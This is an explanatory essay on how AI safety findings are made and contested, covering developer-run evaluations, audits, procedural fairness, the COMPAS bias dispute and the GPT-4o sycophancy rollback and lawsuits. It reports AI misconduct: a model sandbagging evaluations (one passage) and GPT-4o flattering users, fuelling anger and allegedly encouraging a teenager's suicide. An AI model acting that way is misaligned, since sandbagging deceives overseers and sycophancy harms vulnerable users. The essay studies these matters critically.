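# Who decides that an AI system is unsafe, and how that finding can be contested

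## What it means to judge an AI system unsafe and to contest the judgement

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. Typical tests measure whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users. In most cases, the company that built the model, known as the developer, decides from the results whether it is safe enough to release. The developer also picks the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and publishes the outcome, usually in a document called a system card.

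Outsiders also test these systems, but mostly on the developer's terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. System cards sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them. Developers that opened their internal records did so under private contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report from studies of early audits that many so-called external assessments were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might be able to veto a bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's written safety policy a score of 10 per cent for having outsiders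 repeat the tests of its safeguards and 25 per cent for sharing results.

A developer's finding may still be correct. The developer knows its system better than anyone else, and Brundage and colleagues concede that outsiders, though more credible, often lack the access to judge risk properly. But a reader of the system card cannot tell a sound finding from one that merely suits the developer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a modest remedy by labelling a score "first-party-only" if every report of it comes from the model's developer. The label warns readers but does not give anyone a way to challenge the score.

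### Who has something at stake

The evaluated party is whoever answers for a finding, usually the developer. A finding of "safe" lets the developer sell the product, while "unsafe" can cost it months of revenue as competitors release theirs. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. A mistaken "safe" also hurts the developer if something later goes wrong in public, though that loss is less certain. A credible outside audit therefore has some value to the developer, because it may catch a fault before it causes an expensive incident, supply evidence in a lawsuit, or win over a government buyer.

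A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a system or checks the developer's claims. Its reputation, income and continued access are at stake, and these interests can conflict. A firm may be lenient because it depends on one developer for its next contract, while an academic may be eager to find flaws because doing so builds a reputation. Papers define the term differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls contracted evaluators "second parties" and reserves "third party" for people with no such tie, whom it credits with a wider range of expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest and a quicker response to new problems. Brundage and colleagues count contracted auditors as third parties if they meet conditions of independence.

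Governments want to prevent harm, but they also buy AI systems and want their own industry to do well. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested systems and found problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to be mostly private, under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep the experts they need and partly to prevent any single institution from holding all the oversight power.

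The people who use an AI system are often different from the people it harms. Wrongly judging a system unsafe deprives its users of a useful product, while wrongly judging it safe may harm someone who never used it, such as the victim of a fraud that the system made easier. Neither group normally has any part in the decision. Investors and insurers are affected less directly, and some insurers have excluded AI-related harm from their policies altogether because they could not price the risk.

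An adverse finding may also affect the model itself, because the developer may retrain, restrict or withdraw it. This would be a loss for the model only if it has interests, which is disputed. Either way, the model can affect the verdict, since it may underperform on a test and appear less capable than it is, which evaluators call sandbagging.

### What kind of claim "unsafe" is

Anyone who calls an AI system unsafe before its release is forecasting harm. Older industries express such forecasts as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

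AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A developer sets a level of ability that would worry it, such as giving real help to an amateur attempting a cyberattack, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches that level. Capability serves as a proxy for risk. A test can show what a model can do, but the resulting harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, what other resources they have and what obstacles they face.

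An objector can contest a finding of "unsafe" or "safe" on several grounds. The test may have been poor, since results can shift with small changes in the wording of prompts, and a model with better tools or more attempts may do far more than it did in the test. The threshold may be in the wrong place or bear little relation to any actual harm. The comparison may also be flawed. Many developers report marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If every company compares its new model with the last release, total risk can rise substantially even though each increase looks small.

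"Defective", by contrast, is a legal judgement about a product, which a court typically reaches after somebody has suffered harm. It means that the product failed to provide the safety people have a right to expect, or that its design or warnings were unreasonable. A chatbot may fall well below every threshold for catastrophic misuse and still be defective because of what it told one vulnerable customer.

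Three activities produce the evidence for these judgements, and people often use their names interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For leading AI developers, they propose audits that also require deep access to non-public information, with several levels of strength.

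Suppose a company reports that its model failed 95 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Giving the model new hacking tasks is evaluation, while checking that the company ran the original tasks on the model it later released is verification. An auditor might do both, and then check whether the company followed its own rule for deciding on release. Anyone contesting an evaluation usually needs a better measurement, whereas a failed verification has to be answered with documentary evidence. A dispute over an audit easily turns into one over the standard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria yet exist for AI systems.

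### The parts of a fair procedure

Administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions about people and companies, has long dealt with contested findings. Ballotpedia reproduces a 1975 list by the American judge Henry Friendly that includes an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, the right to know the opposing evidence and the right to present one's own. These are essential, as are a chance to answer, reasons for the decision and review by somebody else.

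For a developer facing an adverse finding, notice means learning what the evaluator concluded and why. Access means seeing the prompts, the model's responses and the scoring rules, since a bare score is almost impossible to rebut. An impartial decision-maker is one whose income and reputation do not depend on the result. An outsider who thinks a developer has wrongly passed its own system needs the same things but usually has a weaker claim to them. In practice, the developer nearly always has standing, the legal term for a recognised right to take part in a proceeding, because it owns the system and holds most of the evidence. To offset this advantage, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason.

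In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process binds governments, so it does not require a private evaluator to give a developer a hearing. But Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, observed that many institutions had come to accept that people facing an adverse decision may know why and respond, even where no law required it. The audit process that Brundage and colleagues propose follows the same principle. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, supply evidence the auditors missed and answer preliminary conclusions. Its objections go on the record where appropriate, and remaining disputes can go to arbitration. They add that someone must control these opportunities carefully, because a company can use its right to correct a draft to soften it.

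Procedures also differ in who gathers the evidence. In an adversarial process, parties with opposed interests each present evidence and challenge the other's, and a neutral person decides. In an inquisitorial process, the decision-maker investigates and questions the parties directly. An audit is closer to the inquisitorial kind, since the auditor both gathers the evidence and reaches the conclusion. Such a process depends on the investigator's diligence and independence. The adversarial kind needs opponents of roughly equal strength, but a developer with the model, the records and the lawyers will seldom face an equal opponent. Also, no one automatically represents the people the system might harm.

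### How much procedure is enough

Every safeguard takes time and money. The standard American method for deciding how much procedural protection a person is owed comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Powell, 1976), a Supreme Court majority opinion in a dispute over disability payments. A state agency had reviewed the medical reports on a man named Eldridge and sent him a letter explaining why it proposed to end his benefits. He replied in writing that it had part of his condition wrong. The agency ended the benefits anyway, and he sued, claiming a right to a full hearing before the payments stopped. Six years earlier, *Goldberg v. Kelly* had established that right for welfare recipients, including the right to confront adverse witnesses.

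Powell weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of any added safeguard; and the public interest, including the cost of the extra procedure. On the private interest, Eldridge would receive back pay if he eventually won, and eligibility did not depend on poverty. On the risk of error, the decision turned mainly on doctors' reports, which a claimant can contest on paper, and Eldridge could already see his file and respond to it. Giving everyone a hearing and continuing their payments in the meantime would cost the public a good deal. Eldridge lost, though he could still have had a hearing afterwards. That hearing would also have been "non-adversary", meaning that the agency sent no lawyer to argue against the claimant. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority's view of the hardship was speculative, and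 pointed out that the family had lost its home to foreclosure and was sleeping in one bed.

The same weighing is harder to settle for an AI system. A developer whose release stops for three months gets no compensation if the finding proves wrong, which is a reason to hear the developer first. But if the finding is right, leaving the system in use during the dispute could injure other people, whereas the risk in Eldridge's case was that some money would be paid in error. That is a reason to act at once and hear the developer promptly afterwards. As for the risk of error, a written exchange can deal with most test results, as it can with most medical reports, provided that the developer sees the underlying material.

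### False alarms and misses

Powell's second factor concerned one kind of error, the wrongful loss of a benefit. A safety finding can be wrong in two ways. It can be a false alarm, where a safe system is found unsafe, or a miss, where an unsafe system is found safe. A challenge affects these two errors very differently, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that 10 of 100 AI systems are unsafe, and that a test catches 8 of these but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. Of the test's 17 flags, 9 are wrong, in large part because unsafe systems are rare in this example. If 50 of the 100 were unsafe, a test with the same error rates would produce 45 flags, of which only 5 would be wrong.

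In this example, the developers of the 17 flagged systems now get a right of reply. Their replies remove 6 of the false flags, but one developer argues well for an unsafe system and gets a correct flag removed too. Ten flags remain and only 3 are wrong, which is a large improvement, but the number of unsafe systems missed rises from 2 to 3. An outside challenge applies to the 83 systems that passed the test. In this example, outsiders who re-examine them find 1 of the 2 unsafe systems and wrongly flag 4 safe ones.

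| Invented example, 100 systems | Flagged | False alarms | Passed | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 17 | 9 | 83 | 2 |
| Test, then developers' right of reply | 10 | 3 | 90 | 3 |
| Test, then outside challenge to the passes | 22 | 13 | 78 | 1 |

The choice between these procedures depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The right of reply removes six false alarms but adds one miss, so it helps on balance only if a miss is less than six times as bad as a false alarm. The outside challenge removes one miss but adds four false alarms, so it helps if a miss is more than four times as bad. Someone worried about engineered pandemics will put the ratio far above six, while someone thinking of a mildly unreliable office assistant might put it near one. The right of reply also requires a decision-maker who can tell a good reply from a merely confident one. If replies cleared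 true flags as readily as false ones, the procedure would just let more systems through.

Appeals are more likely to reveal mistaken findings against a party than mistaken findings in its favour. The parties in Eldridge's case argued over how often the agency's decisions were overturned. Depending on the calculation, the rate ranged from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of those that claimants had appealed at one stage. Powell distrusted both numbers, partly because claimants could add new evidence during the process. Both also miss cases in which the agency wrongly left someone on benefits, because that person had no reason to appeal. A developer whose unsafe system has passed has no reason to appeal either, so a mistaken pass will generally remain in place until somebody outside the company has the access and the standing to dispute it.

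## COMPAS: a dispute in which both sides had the data

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica checked risk scores from a program called COMPAS against the later criminal records of thousands of people, and published its data. COMPAS estimated how likely a criminal defendant was to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, had designed it to help prison and probation services decide who needed treatment or close supervision, but by 2016 judges in several states also saw the scores before sentencing.

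COMPAS used a defendant's criminal record and an interview to give scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race was not among the questions, though one of Northpointe's founders said a score would lose accuracy if it left out everything that correlates with race, such as poverty and joblessness. The company did not disclose how it turned the answers into a score.

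Few outsiders had tested COMPAS. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reports that New York State began using it in 2001 but published no full evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not look at race. A 2009 study by the company's founder and two colleagues found the score almost equally accurate for black and white men, at 67 and 69 per cent, but did not examine whether its errors affected the two groups differently.

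### What ProPublica found

ProPublica chose Broward County in Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office handed over the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They then checked whether each person was arrested again within two years, the period Northpointe's guide gave for its predictions. After dropping people they could not follow for long enough, they had 7,214 defendants. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, supervision agencies took more interest in these than in low scores.

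| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low-risk score (miss rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended (precision) | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have received a low-risk label. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, ProPublica reported that black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

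### Northpointe's rebuttal and the replies to it

Northpointe objected by letter before the article appeared. Afterwards it analysed ProPublica's data and published a 37-page critique. The company "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias in *Response to ProPublica*, a public statement issued under equivant, the brand that later sold COMPAS.

Northpointe's main argument rested on precision, the last row of the table. A judge doesn't know what a defendant will do, and wants to know what share of people with the same score go on to reoffend. COMPAS's precision was about equal for the two groups. Northpointe held that the unequal false positive rates naturally resulted from applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different score distributions, and that they were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". It also complained that counting medium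 scores as higher risk had inflated the false positives.

Three other researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS was biased. They checked whether a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants, a property called calibration, and found that it did.

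ProPublica replied in July 2016 that it stood by its findings. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being labeled higher risk anyway, and that chance was much greater for black defendants than for white ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that raising the cut-off to count only high scores made the disparity worse, with a false positive rate for black defendants three times that for white ones. ProPublica also conceded an error in the records of four of the 10,985 people, which did not change its results.

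The two measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in its plain-language reply. It described the 45 and 23 per cent figures as the share of higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. The figures were correct, but they are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. By ProPublica's own counts, COMPAS misclassified 37 per cent of higher-risk black defendants and 41 per cent of higher-risk white defendants, so white defendants fared slightly worse on that measure.

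### Why both sides were right

Within months, two groups of researchers worked out why the sides could not agree. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the reoffending rate p, the precision PPV, the miss rate FNR and the false positive rate FPR depend on one another.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from simple counting. If half of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, p is 0.5, and a tool with a miss rate of 0.35 correctly flags 325 of the 500 future reoffenders. If its precision is 0.6, it also wrongly flags about 217 people. All of them are among the 500 who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 43 per cent.

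In a second group of 1,000 people, 400 will reoffend. A tool with the same precision and miss rate correctly flags 260 of them and wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of about 29 per cent. A higher-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to get one in the first group as in the second.

A designer can equalise the false positive rates, but then either precision or the share of reoffenders missed will differ between races. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had the same precision and false positive rate for black defendants as for white defendants, it would miss around 70 per cent of black reoffenders, compared with 28 per cent in ProPublica's data. Another option is to let precision differ, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thought unequal precision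 might sometimes be the best choice, but separate cut-offs would mean openly using race to decide who counts as high risk.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result about scores with many levels. They considered three conditions: a score should mean the same chance of reoffending in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in each group, and so should non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires being close to one of those two situations. The proof also applies to human judges who assign risk, so replacing the software with a person would not remove the conflict.

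Northpointe was therefore right that its scores were about equally precise, and ProPublica was right that the errors hurt black defendants more. Both measures predated the dispute. Calibration was an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, and ProPublica had borrowed its error tables from a 2006 study of a different risk tool. Hamilton (2019), who studied how the two sides argued, lists the choice of which classification error to report as the first of their strategies. The two sides had no agreed standard for deciding which error mattered more, and more data could not have supplied one.

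Some gap was mathematically unavoidable, but a tool can still produce a larger gap than it has to, so the mathematics did not fully clear COMPAS. Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Outsiders could not easily establish the cause of the remaining difference because only Northpointe had the full calculation.

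Both sides also used data that counted reoffending only when it led to an arrest, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police had solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some of the apparent false positives may therefore have been people who did reoffend. If police catch offenders of one race more readily than those of another, policing accounts for part of the difference in recorded reoffending rates and also distorts the comparison of errors.

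### What outsiders did with the data

ProPublica had put its data and calculations online, so other people could recompute the results without asking either side. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) made the most important correction. ProPublica had made a mistake in building its dataset that left too many reoffenders in it, raising the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error affected the precision figures, on which Northpointe's defence relied, but hardly changed the false positive and miss rates, and ProPublica's main finding still held. The error was not among the objections that ProPublica had listed and answered in 2016, and it was a third party that found it three years later. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same dataset to examine how COMPAS performed for Hispanic defendants, whom the original dispute had largely ignored.

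The dispute was possible because the scores and arrests were public records, and two years was long enough to check the predictions. Someone who doubts an AI developer's safety results usually has neither the individual test results nor a public record of later harm to compare them with.

Outsiders could use the public data to measure COMPAS's errors fairly well, but they had to rely on the company's account of what went into the scores. *Machine Bias* had described the scores as derived from 137 questions. Dressel and Farid later gave the same number of inputs in a *Science Advances* paper, which argued that ordinary people could predict reoffending at least as well as COMPAS. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this number false and stated that the risk score used only six inputs, since most of the questions concerned a defendant's needs. *Broader Issues Surrounding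 Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) then argued that the company's guide may have misdescribed how the score used age, and that this had misled ProPublica.

### The man who could not inspect his score

Neither ProPublica nor the academics could order anyone to change or stop using COMPAS. A court could, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court was already considering the program when *Machine Bias* came out. The court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) seven weeks later.

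Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences together included six years of confinement.

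Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. His expert witness, David Thompson, added that the judge did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. In his *Reply Brief* (2015), Loomis accepted that prison services might properly use the program to allocate resources, and objected only to its use in sentencing.

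Loomis lost. The justices pointed out that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his past, and could have corrected any mistakes or argued that other facts made the score wrong. This gave him only a limited form of the right to know the opposing evidence. He could check that the form gave the right number of arrests, but he could not know how much weight the program gave each one or whether that weight was sensible.

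The court did restrict how judges could use the scores. Judges could consider a score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone could live safely under supervision, or setting the terms of that supervision. They could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor on supervision. They also had to give reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score. In practice the permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that an offender cannot safely live in the community has nearly decided on prison. The court accepted the trial judge's later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, which Loomis could hardly disprove.

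Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores also had to carry written warnings that Northpointe had kept the tool's weighting secret, that the scores identified high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk. The report also had to mention that Wisconsin had not yet validated the tool on its own population, and that Northpointe had not developed it for sentencing. These warnings are accurate, but a judge could do little with them, because knowing that a score may be too high for some black defendants does not help a judge work out whether it is too high for the one in court.

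Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in *Machine Bias*, said that courts should not admit risk assessments unless both parties could see all the data behind them, in an "open, full-court adversarial proceeding". Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in Loomis's case but would have required judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the justices repeatedly asked both sides at the hearing how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief explaining it, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought the refusal was a mistake, because the court "needed all the help it could get" and could have taken the company's financial interest into account.

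The majority cited ProPublica's analysis and noted that Northpointe disputed it. It also cited conflicting studies from California and a favourable one from New York, but said it was in no position to judge the science. The court was the only body involved with the power to decide the dispute over bias, and it left the dispute unresolved. Northpointe, now called equivant, has since cited the ruling in its favour, stating on its web page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

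## GPT-4o: overruled testers, users who sued and users who objected to its removal

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could work from public records, but no such records existed for GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and used as the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT for over a year. OpenAI held the test results and conversation logs, while each user could see only their own conversations. People still challenged OpenAI's decisions about the model. Some of the company's testers had doubts about an update, families sued over deaths, and customers protested when OpenAI removed it.

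### The update that felt slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people even when this made its advice worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who had poor mental health or relied on the chatbot emotionally.

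OpenAI traced the fault to the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

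The update had to pass several checks before release. Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly dealt with malicious users but also tested answers about suicide and health. Expert staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings and usage.

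The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy, a risk that staff had discussed in GPT-4o for some time but that none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who had tried it liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

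The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI's own account, which he was commenting on, also shows why the A/B test was poor evidence. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that test whether or not its answers were good for anyone.

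Still, the testers had not made a strong case. Many harmless updates probably feel slightly off to some people, so letting any such feeling stop a release would cause frequent false alarms. OpenAI's post-mortem does not include the number of testers who objected or how often similar doubts had proved groundless. It does show that the launch process had no settled rule for weighing testers' doubts against good scores.

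OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, watched the early signals over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from the same week, OpenAI also promised to change the model's training.

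OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight and release some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations, which it had not done in April because it expected the change to be subtle. These reforms gave internal testers more influence, but OpenAI still employed them and made the final decision, and nobody outside the company had the power to check whether it followed the new rules.

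### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his suicide. Because he died about two weeks before the sycophantic update, their lawsuit concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had considered fit for use. Restoring an earlier version in April therefore did not resolve their complaint.

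The parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. The *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) makes seven claims. The most important are design defect and failure to warn, each brought under both strict liability and negligence. To prove negligence, the parents have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, OpenAI can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

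California law offers two ways to prove that a design is defective. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is how *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raines' claim. Alternatively, a plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, OpenAI would have to defend publicly a trade-off it had made in private for GPT-4o.

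Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a dispute over ChatGPT's design. The family alleges that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. The family also claims that OpenAI failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. The complaint further alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o ahead of a Google product. Outsiders could hardly confirm or refute the allegation about testing without the company's records.

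OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its reply to the court, which Thubron summarises in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argued that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms, which forbid asking for advice about suicide. It also said that his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, and that by his own account he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively from the chat logs and gave the court fuller versions under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

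The misuse argument depends largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen such conversations. OpenAI's post-mortem on the April update, published in May 2025 after Adam had died, contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that it tested models' answers to questions about suicide, which suggests that it expected people to raise the subject. But it also wrote that far fewer people seemed to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus then.

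Other families filed similar suits, and in February 2026 a judge grouped Raine with eleven of them so that a single court could handle their common questions. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam's father opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. Raine, the oldest of the twelve, now had to wait for cases filed months later. Judge Ethan Schulman became the coordinating judge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported in August that he had appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee to run the plaintiffs' side.

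By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes the latest, brought by the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, and reports that the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is legally a product. The central question, whether GPT-4o was defective, was still unresolved more than fifteen months after the Raines sued.

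### What a lawsuit adds to a system card

A reader of a system card sees the results that the developer chose to publish and cannot question anyone about them. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, in a stage called discovery. Seven plaintiffs who asked for the ChatGPT cases to be grouped told the court to expect terabytes of electronic data and testimony from company staff and experts. If the cases reach discovery, lawyers could ask for the testers' original notes on a model and the messages in which managers decided to release it.

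Discovery also helps the developer. A company accused in a newspaper article can only issue a statement, but in a lawsuit OpenAI can ask the court to order the release of relevant medical records and can question the family's witnesses. Each side may also hire experts. The family's might say that ChatGPT's persistent memory and humanlike manner made a vulnerable teenager dependent on it, and OpenAI's might answer that he was already ill and that the chatbot made no difference. The experts have to defend their opinions under cross-examination, and neither side decides who is right.

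The outcome also depends on who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A developer's internal review may have no such rule, and in April 2025 OpenAI went ahead with the release despite its doubts. Under California's second test for a defective design, the burden shifts to the defendant once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the harm. OpenAI would then lose if it could not show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

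Much of this evidence may never become public. The chat logs that OpenAI submitted in Raine are sealed. But a developer that wants secrecy has to persuade a judge, and OpenAI largely failed to do so in a separate set of cases. Families and public bodies brought those suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, in which the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

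OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, partly to protect the Canadian police investigation. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley noted that no Canadian authority had formally requested this, and on 3 December 2026 she ordered most of the material in the complaints made public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed OpenAI to withhold only one name and the passages with practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. When a company writes a system card, it decides for itself whether to make that kind of redaction.

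### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability generally applies to products, not services. If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI maintains, the Raines may still be able to sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. In October 2026, OpenAI made a similar argument to a federal court in Florida in a case over a university shooting. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told the court that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

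The leading American ruling on this question came from another Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life after using Character.AI, an app for talking to simulated characters. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy.

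On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. The defendants had also argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, but Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that it was speech. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) made the decision sound more final than it was.

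Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to sycophancy, because a model's tendency to agree with people comes from its training but appears only in what it writes. A plaintiff can describe an encouraging reply to a suicidal teenager as the result of a faulty design, and the company can describe the same reply as expression.

The parties in Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which does not bind the California judge in Raine. The public learned little about the app's safety beyond Garcia's allegations and the company's denials.

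### The European rules

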